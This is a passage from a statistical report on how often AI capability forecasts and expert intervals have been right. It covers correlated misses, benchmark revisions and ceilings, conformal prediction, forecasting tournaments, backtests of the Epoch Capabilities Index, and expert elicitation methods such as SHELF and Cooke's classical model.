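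With ten forecasts, a forecaster who misses three times as often as promised will still pass the test about two times in three. For a short record, "no significant evidence of poor calibration" is therefore very weak evidence that the forecaster is well calibrated.

These figures assume independent forecasts, and AI forecasts are rarely independent. Thirty questions about 2026 might cover thirty benchmarks, but a single breakthrough could raise the scores on most of them. If each pair of misses has a correlation ρ, the hit rate over n questions varies as much as it would over

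n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about three. Adding more questions about the same year hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. Spreading the 30 questions evenly over three years would be worth about eight independent questions, if the years were unrelated.

Correlation between misses also makes the usual tests misleading. In the beta-binomial, a common model of clustered misses, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a well-calibrated forecaster in the 30-question test from 2.6 to 17 percent. It also lowers the chance of detecting 70 percent coverage from 84 to 52 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster would have no misses about half the time, compared with 4 percent if the questions were independent. One year's questions therefore give only weak evidence about calibration,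 whether the score is perfect or poor.

### When the measure changes

The tests so far assume that the outcome is on the same scale as the forecast. METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how this assumption can fail. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but the two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. A forecast of 100 to 200 minutes for GPT-5 would have contained the old estimate but not the new one.

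The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days. Over a year, that raises the forecast time horizon by about 50 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. A forecaster who extended the old trend and came in too low on the new scale may have missed partly because they were wrong about AI and partly because the measurement changed.

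Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected AI systems and tried to measure how the two versions relate. For seven systems measured on both versions, Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same percentage, leaving the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, an old doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

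Forecasters could use such a line to convert old forecasts to the new scale, but seven systems are too few to estimate it well. Costa calculates that about 31 systems with the same spread would be needed to reliably detect a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1. The conversion can also depend on the choice of scale. For six systems tested on both the MMLU benchmark and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on one common scale for percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic one. MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different skills, so no formula can make the two benchmarks fully equivalent.

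### Ceilings and missing outcomes

A benchmark can also become too easy to show whether a forecast was right. METR warned about time horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that model as the last point on METR's chart. If METR can say only that a later model's time horizon is above 16 hours, a forecast of 5 to 12 hours is clearly a miss, but a forecast of 10 to 30 hours could be a hit or a miss.

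Dropping the unclear cases would bias the record, because outcomes above a benchmark's ceiling are the ones that would show that a forecaster had underestimated progress. Suppose a forecaster gives an interval of 10 to 30 hours for each of ten models. Six come out between 10 and 16 hours, and four reach 50 hours, which is beyond what the benchmark can measure. The true hit rate is 60 percent, but it rises to 100 percent if the analyst discards those four.

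When some outcomes are unclear, it is safer to report two hit rates, one counting all the unclear cases as hits and the other counting them all as misses. Here the rates are 100 and 60 percent, which shows how uncertain the forecaster's record still is. For benchmarks scored in percent, the outcome can never be above an interval that extends to 100, so a hit is weak evidence that the forecaster foresaw the speed of progress.

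Some outcomes are also missing because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. Its page from 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. A forecast about "the best model that METR has measured" can still be scored, but it is partly a forecast of which models METR chooses to measure.

### Few independent sources

Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. To measure this concentration, Costa squared each source's share of the results and added the squares, which gave 0.542. Dividing 1 by this sum gives 1.85, so the 16 sources in the record are about as diverse as two sources that each supplied half the results.

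That count probably overstates METR's dominance somewhat. Costa records a 50 percent and an 80 percent horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results, and both horizons for a system come from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share from 73 to 58 percent. Costa also stresses that the audit is a selected sample that does not represent all AI evaluation.

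Results from one source share its mistakes. If METR's human times for long tasks are too high, every forecast scored against them is affected in the same way, and more METR measurements will not reveal the error. Costa concludes that a dated forecast should specify which benchmark version it uses, how it links versions, and how it will be tested if the measure changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the errors from a backtest to set the width of the next interval. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) describes a version for time series. The forecaster backtests a series of forecasts, records how far each one was from the outcome, and chooses a width that would have covered the required share of recent errors. The forecaster then places an interval of this width around the next forecast.

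Suppose a forecaster has nine past errors on the ECI, the largest of which is 2.9 points, and now predicts a score of 170. The conformal interval is 170 ± 2.9. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, it has one chance in ten of being the largest. The interval therefore has 90 percent coverage (ignoring ties), whatever the shape of the error distribution. A poor forecasting model produces wide intervals, but their coverage is still 90 percent. The central forecast could come from a model with a strong prior, since the coverage does not depend on the prior being right.

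The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally probable. Most time series do not meet this condition. If AI progress speeds up and the model does not account for this, the newest error will tend to be the largest, and 90 percent intervals will contain the outcome less than 90 percent of the time.

Halkiewicz's version uses only the most recent errors, which reflect current conditions better. A short window of errors gives a noisy estimate of the interval's width, while a long one includes outdated errors. If the error distribution drifts smoothly, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the series, and the error in coverage shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. In tests on six real series and 93 from a forecasting competition, using recent errors beat using the whole history in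 86 percent of comparisons. Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90 percent at short and medium horizons.

AI forecasters would struggle to collect enough past errors. A 90 percent conformal interval with the exact guarantee needs at least nine, and a 95 percent interval needs 19. Nine six-month forecasts that don't overlap take four and a half years, and both the AI systems and the benchmarks change greatly in that time. Bryant and Liu propose a conformal method for predicting how well larger training runs will perform, but its guarantee would also require errors on the larger runs to behave like those on the smaller ones.

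### A field with many histories

Demographers can test long-range Bayesian intervals much more thoroughly. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) tested BayesTFR, the Bayesian model behind the United Nations' fertility projections, along with a neural network and several simpler models. They refitted each model three times, on data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, and each time forecast the next 15 years for 144 countries and territories, which gave them 432 forecast paths.

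BayesTFR's 80 and 95 percent intervals had close to their nominal coverage overall. But in populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, fertility fell below the 80 percent interval in 19.6 percent of cases, almost twice the expected 10 percent. In the last five forecast years, coverage for this group was only about 63 percent. The model forecast that fertility would stabilise or recover at levels where it mostly kept falling.

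The recovery part of BayesTFR uses a prior based on countries where fertility had already risen again. Demographers first estimated it from 21 countries, 19 of them European. A test on Europe alone might have missed the failure of the intervals. Ciganda and colleagues tested 144 populations, so they could see that the intervals failed and for which group.

Their test has some of the same weaknesses as an AI backtest. Demographers published BayesTFR in 2011 and its recovery model in 2014, after all three forecast origins, so its design benefits from hindsight. Ciganda and colleagues acknowledge that they developed their regression models after seeing some of the historical results. The forecast periods also overlap, and neighbouring populations share shocks. The three best models all predicted that fertility would rise after 2006 in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but it fell in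 all four. If misses had a correlation of even 0.05, the 144 populations at each origin would provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones.

Eighteen is still far more than AI forecasters have. Their nearest equivalent to a set of countries would be a set of benchmarks, each with its own history. But countries have separate populations, whereas the same few models set the records on most benchmarks, so one unexpectedly strong release can cause misses on many of them at once.

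## How often AI capability forecasts have been right

Most published records of AI forecasts do not include enough information to calculate coverage. An analyst needs the limits of each interval as well as the outcome, but forecasters have usually published only a median or an average error. With a median, an analyst can tell whether an outcome was higher or lower than the median forecast, but not how often the same forecasters' 90 percent intervals would have contained the outcome.

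### Tournaments from 2019 and 2022

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed a tournament it had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts were full probability distributions, so each answer has a PIT value. The 69 values looked evenly spread, as they should for a calibrated forecaster.

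The even spread arose partly because pooling the questions hid opposite errors. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly.

The test for evenness was also not very sensitive. With 69 values, forecasts can pass at the usual 5 percent significance level with up to about 26 percent of outcomes below their 10th percentile, when only 10 percent should be there. Open Philanthropy found a problem in that range. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, outcomes between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as those below the 10th.

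The forecasts did contain some information, since about 70 percent scored better than a flat distribution over the possible range. Metaculus analyzed all the AI forecasts on its site and also found that they clearly beat naive baselines. But a forecast can beat a naive baseline and still have intervals that are too narrow.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. It brought together 169 people, who were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, meaning people with a proven record in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions that resolved by mid-2025. There were 38 of these, out of 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group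 had assigned to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

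These figures give a rough count of hits if each is read as the probability that the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. The outcome then lies inside the group's central 90 percent interval if the figure is above 5 percent, and inside the 80 percent interval if it is above 10 percent. On this reading, the superforecasters' 90 percent intervals contained three of the four outcomes, but their 80 percent intervals contained only one. The experts' 90 percent intervals contained all four, and their 80 percent intervals contained three.

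If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would see results as surprising as the superforecasters' less than 1 percent of the time, and results as surprising as the experts' about 13 percent of the time. But the same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they may amount to little more than one surprise, to which the superforecasters gave a probability of about 10 percent and the experts about 25 percent. The Olympiad question also had a built-in bias, because forecasters predicted the year of the first AI gold medal and the question could resolve by 2025 only if the medal came early.

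The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively.

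Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little guidance on whose long-range forecasts to believe.

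### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, two groups used very different methods to forecast results on the same three benchmarks. One group was the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

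Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead used a statistical model that takes a leading AI model's release date and predicts its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score.

They chose this method after backtesting six alternatives on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models. Another method did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked. They scored the backtest only by the size of the errors, so there is no coverage figure. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

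| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 87 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 66 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | no forecast | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
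| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

The first two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues in the table assume that developers tune the software around the model to get the best results. For models in a simple, uniform set-up, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 55 percent on Cybench, but the best public scores do not test those forecasts. Their RE-Bench forecast also assumed little tuning, which may partly explain why it missed.

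Both groups' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read some survey respondents' explanations of their Cybench forecasts and found that some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny. The statistical model's forecast was also too low, by 16 points, even though it didn't rely on such judgments.

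The survey results give only medians, which are not enough to compute the survey's coverage. The outcome was above the median on four of the five benchmarks, though two of those four medians were almost exactly right. If each outcome were equally likely to land on either side of its median, four or more of the five would be above 19 percent of the time.

Pimpale and colleagues published 95 percent intervals for the dates on which scores would pass certain thresholds. For a RE-Bench score of 1, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with a best estimate of December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. The interval therefore appears to have contained the actual date, but this was likely because it spans almost eight years.

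Their interval for a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. No system had reached 90 percent by the end of 2025, so this interval can miss only if no system does so by September 2027. The Cybench interval began in April 2026, so it could also miss if a system reached the target score before then. One apparent hit among three such intervals is not enough to estimate coverage.

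The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared gap between these probabilities and the outcomes is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the questions partly tested whether respondents could predict the company's decisions.

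The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that a respondent who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

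The AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than either group. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes many specific predictions for 2025. When the project graded them in early 2026, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The project averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The scenario gave single values without intervals, so its coverage cannot be calculated.

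### Time horizons

METR originally found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months, a trend that can be extended to make forecasts. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's current tasks. Extending the trend from there gives about 6.5 hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the six-month forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, although METR's interval for the model was wide enough to include 6.5 hours.

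METR's later doubling time of 131 days would have given 9.4 hours. Ajeya Cotra had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but the next year her range for the end of 2026 lasted less than two months before a large revision.

The most recent panel forecast concerns the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

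If the horizon rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, it will have doubled about every seven months, the same rate as METR's oldest trend. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach nearly 6 hours by then. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median forecast was already below that figure, and the other two medians were only about 20 minutes above it, with more than seven months left.

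These forecasts could still be scored as too high, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. If METR publishes no higher figure by the end of the year, the official answer will be 3.1 hours, and the experts will appear to have overestimated progress, though the result would reflect the limits of METR's tasks more than the capabilities of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives only medians for this question, so again no interval can be scored.

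### The ECI trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a small backtest with real intervals. Epoch AI lists 13 models since September 2024 that set a new record on release. Take the first five, fit a straight line to their scores, and calculate the usual 90 percent prediction interval for the sixth on the day it came out. Then add the sixth model, refit the line and forecast the seventh, and so on:

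| Next record | Forecast | 90 percent interval | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150.5 | 146.5 to 154.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 149.5 to 155.8 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 149.9 to 156.3 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 151.2 to 156.6 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7 to 158.8 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | 154.9 to 159.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 157.1 to 161.66 | 161.71 |
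| Claude Fable 5 | 161.8 | 159.3 to 164.3 | 162.5 |

Seven of the eight intervals contain the score, and the other misses by 0.05 points. The hit rate of 88 percent is as close to 90 percent as eight forecasts can get. But even if the forecasts were independent, so small a sample would be compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 47 to 99.7 percent.

The test also benefits from hindsight. It uses scores from September 2026 rather than those Epoch AI had published at each date, and it starts the line where Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up. A forecaster at the time would not have known the release dates either. The average forecast is for only about six weeks ahead.

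A fairer test came in the autumn, because Epoch AI calculated its own prediction intervals from data as of 1 September. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A score of 169 is above the trend line but inside the interval for any date in September or October.

Fable 5.2 is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and interpolating between the dates in Epoch AI's table gives an interval of 164.4 to 173.9 for that day. The reported score of 174 is rounded, so the unrounded score could be inside the interval or just above it. The reported score is about six points above the trend line, or five months of progress at the earlier rate.

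The direction of this result matters more than whether it counts as a hit or a miss. In the backtest, four of the last five scores were above the forecast and the other was almost exactly on it. Both autumn scores were also above the trend line. If progress has sped up, straight-line forecasts will keep being too low, and scores will start to land regularly above their intervals.

A correct ECI forecast would also not show how useful the models are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

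### Intervals inside training experiments

Researchers who predict the results of training runs can test intervals on far more data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs of openly available language models. Given a new model's accuracy during the first 20 percent of training, the network predicts the model's accuracy on each of 66 tasks for the remaining 80 percent. The predictions include a 10th and a 90th percentile.

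The range between these two percentiles should contain 80 percent of the later results, and it contained 77.6 percent. For a simpler version that used only past accuracies, and not how well the model predicted individual words, the figure was 74.6 percent. The tests covered 18 training runs that were not in the network's training data. Some involved models up to 12 times as large as any in that data, and one used a different type of architecture.

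Coverage was only 2.4 percentage points below the stated level, which is evidence that the intervals are about the right width, if slightly too narrow. That shortfall could be chance, because the thousands of individual results come from just 18 runs, and results from the same run tend to rise and fall together.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of finished models that they had withheld from their data. Their method assumes that models from the same family share hidden strengths, such as skill at mathematics, and estimates these from the family's other members. It gives a 95 percent prediction interval for the withheld model's score on each of 12 benchmarks.

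Cai and colleagues report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual score, but give no percentage with this statement. With 11 test models there could be up to 132 intervals, and at 95 percent coverage six or seven of those should miss. "Nearly all" could mean 95 percent coverage, or 99 percent from intervals that are wider than necessary. They found that the width came mainly from scatter in the scores, and much less from uncertainty about the model's parameters, so more training data would not narrow the intervals much.

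Both experiments used information that forecasters of leading models lack. Hu and colleagues could see the first fifth of a training run, and Cai and colleagues knew how smaller models from the same family had scored. Someone forecasting the best AI of next December doesn't know its design or size, and the company that will build it may not have decided them yet. Good coverage in these experiments shows that well-calibrated intervals are possible when many similar cases exist, but not that anyone can produce them for the leading models a year ahead.

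### Do the misses share a direction?

Ten of the 11 capability outcomes above that can be compared with a central forecast came in higher or earlier than forecast. Counting each result once, the 11 are the four from the 2022 tournament, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey and the two autumn ECI scores. If each outcome were an independent coin toss, the probability of at least ten coming in higher or earlier than forecast would be about 0.6 percent.

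Those ten are not independent, though, and two were nearly exact. With the correlation of 0.3 from the previous section's example, 11 outcomes carry about as much information as three independent ones. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so the agreement among the ten could be chance.

The direction of the error also depends on who made the forecast. The 2022 superforecasters expected slow progress and were the most surprised. The AI Digest respondents expected fast progress and came close on several benchmarks, while *AI 2027* predicted even faster progress and was too early. A general tendency to underestimate AI would not explain this pattern. It could explain the benchmark results from the Metaculus tournament, but an earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

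Simply raising every forecast is also not a safe way to correct for past errors. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had not accounted for reasoning models, but their forecast for tuned systems on SWE-bench Verified was too high. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them sharply in November 2026.

More questions about the same few years would not settle whether forecasters are biased or were unlucky. Most of the records cover 2022 to 2026, when the rapid improvement of chatbots and the arrival of reasoning models affected nearly every benchmark. An analyst needs about 20 independent questions to detect badly overconfident intervals. If each year supplies at most 3.3, as in the previous section's example, collecting them would take at least six years, assuming that each year's surprises are unrelated to the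 previous year's.

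## How expert judgement becomes a prior, and how often experts' intervals are right

AI forecasters have few resolved questions to check their judgement against, but experts in other fields have given thousands of intervals that researchers could compare with the true values. Most of these experts were overconfident. The way the analyst asks the questions and combines the answers also affects how overconfident the final prior is.

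### From an opinion to a distribution

Anthony O'Hagan, a statistician, developed the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF) with Jeremy Oakley. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes using it in a one-day workshop for a UK government project, where five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. A prior for an AI milestone could go through the same steps:

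1. Define the quantity so precisely that all the experts are answering the same question.
2. Choose the experts, usually four to eight, and brief them. They read a dossier of evidence, so that they don't rely on whatever comes to mind first, and practise on another quantity.
3. Ask each expert privately for a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles (the values with a quarter of the probability below and above them).
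4. Fit a distribution to each expert's answers.
5. Show the experts what the fitted distribution implies, and let them revise their answers.
6. Combine the experts' views into one distribution.

Experts' AI forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first. Priors built on the two wordings would differ by decades, even with the same evidence.

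The form of the question also changes the answers. O'Hagan asked course participants for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and that they had more than 2 million. People who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, because the first number anchored them. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey may have had a similar effect. In another exercise, participants forecast how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7 percent, but a total of 10.4 percent when O'Hagan split that category in two. The sample was small, but a survey that offers ranges of dates for an AI milestone could produce the same bias.

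In a third exercise, O'Hagan asked participants for an upper limit on a taxi journey's duration, either one they were 95 percent confident in or one they were "almost sure" of. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. If people can't tell 95 percent confidence from near certainty, they will answer a request for a 95 percent interval with a range that just feels safe. SHELF therefore uses the plausible range only to make experts think about extremes, and fits the distribution to the quartiles.

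The drawback is that the experts never state the tails. In an example from Oakley (2023), *SHELF-package*, two experts agree on a lower quartile of 25, a median of 30 and an upper quartile of 40 for a quantity between 0 and 100. The beta distribution fitted to these values in SHELF's software guide puts 28.3 percent of the probability below 25, where the experts had said 25 percent, and has a 5th percentile of 15.2. The experts can object to that 5th percentile in step 5, but it came from the choice of curve. A log Student t distribution fits slightly better and has heavier tails, so it would give a wider 90 percent interval from the same answers.

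### Agreement or averaging

In SHELF, the experts reveal their private answers, discuss why they differ, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. In Oakley's example, expert A began with a median of 40 and quartiles of 30 and 50, and expert B with a median of 25 and quartiles of 20 and 35. The middle half of the distribution they agreed on runs from 25 to 40. If the analyst had averaged their two original distributions instead, the middle half would have been wider, from about 22 to 44.

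Oakley invented these numbers, but they illustrate the risk. Groups tend to become overconfident because they seek agreement, and a senior or forceful member can dominate. O'Hagan acknowledges both problems and relies on an experienced facilitator to prevent them. He favours discussion because it lets experts share knowledge, whereas an average of their distributions may match nobody's beliefs. He concedes that a group's "consensus" may also be a compromise that nobody believes.

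Averaging experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities can also produce overconfident intervals. Suppose one expert's 90 percent interval is 10 to 20 and another's is 30 to 40. Averaging the limits gives 20 to 30, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives an interval from about 11 to 39, which reflects their disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) evaluates averaged percentiles on 33 expert panels. In 18 of them, a statistical test against the true answers rejected the averaged percentiles at the 5 percent level, when one or two rejections would be normal for a calibrated method.

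AI surveys often report something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a late 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that leading AI companies' value per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25 percent chance that it would be $21 million or more. If these figures are medians of each percentile across the panel, the range between them describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts.

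### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model averages the experts' distributions, giving more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas.

Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question. These divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the N true answers that fell into each interval. The calibration score is

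Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

The information score rewards narrow intervals. For each question the analyst sets a background range that includes all the experts' percentiles, plus a margin. If rᵢ is the share of this range that the expert's i-th interval takes up, the score with a uniform background is

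Inf = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to Cal × Inf, or is zero if Cal is below a cut-off.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. For simplicity, the background range is always 0 to 100, every median is 50, and each expert gives the same interval every time:

| Expert | 90 percent interval | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cut-off |
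| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 to 75 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 53 percent |
| B | 35 to 65 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 44 percent |
| C | 40 to 60 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 3 percent |

C has the narrowest intervals but gets almost no weight, because five of the ten answers fell outside them. B missed three but gets nearly as much weight as A, because three misses in ten are weak evidence of overconfidence and B's intervals are more informative than A's. The direction of the misses also matters. If all three answers that B missed had been above B's intervals, with five answers still below B's medians, B's calibration score would have been 0.04 and B's weight 8 percent.

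The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This often excludes almost all the experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 panels.

### How experts have done

O'Hagan reports that in older studies of overconfidence, people's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than 95 percent of the true values, and perhaps as few as 65 percent. He adds that these studies may overstate overconfidence, because many asked about facts from reference books, such as the lengths of rivers, and researchers may have picked facts that were interesting because they were surprising. Even reasonable 95 percent intervals would miss such facts more than 5 percent of the time.

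Seed questions in a professional study avoid some of this problem because they concern the experts' own work, but the results are still poor. In the 33 panels, only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. On ten questions, an expert with well-placed medians would score below 0.005 if six answers fell outside the intervals, three on each side, or if four fell outside on the same side. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the record to 49 panels, on subjects from volcanoes to antibiotic resistance. Of 516 experts, 133 scored above 0.05. If all of them had been calibrated, about 490 would have.

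Some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 studies by shuffling the answers in each panel among its members 1,000 times. If good scores were luck, shuffling would make no difference. The real panel's average calibration score should then beat 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

It is harder to test whether weighting experts by performance improves a forecast, because the answers to the main questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, and in 42 of the 49 panels in the later set.

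Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. A later test of the same kind, on 40 studies, found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, weights based on how well each expert predicted the tosses are equal, and the combined forecast is 50 percent. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast gives the omitted tail only a 32 percent chance.

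This is a good reply to the critics, but performance weights did better because they produced much narrower distributions, not because they improved coverage. Out of sample, the average calibration score in the 49 panels was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. An analyst who mainly wants 90 percent intervals that contain 90 percent of outcomes has little reason to prefer performance weights to a plain average of the experts' distributions.

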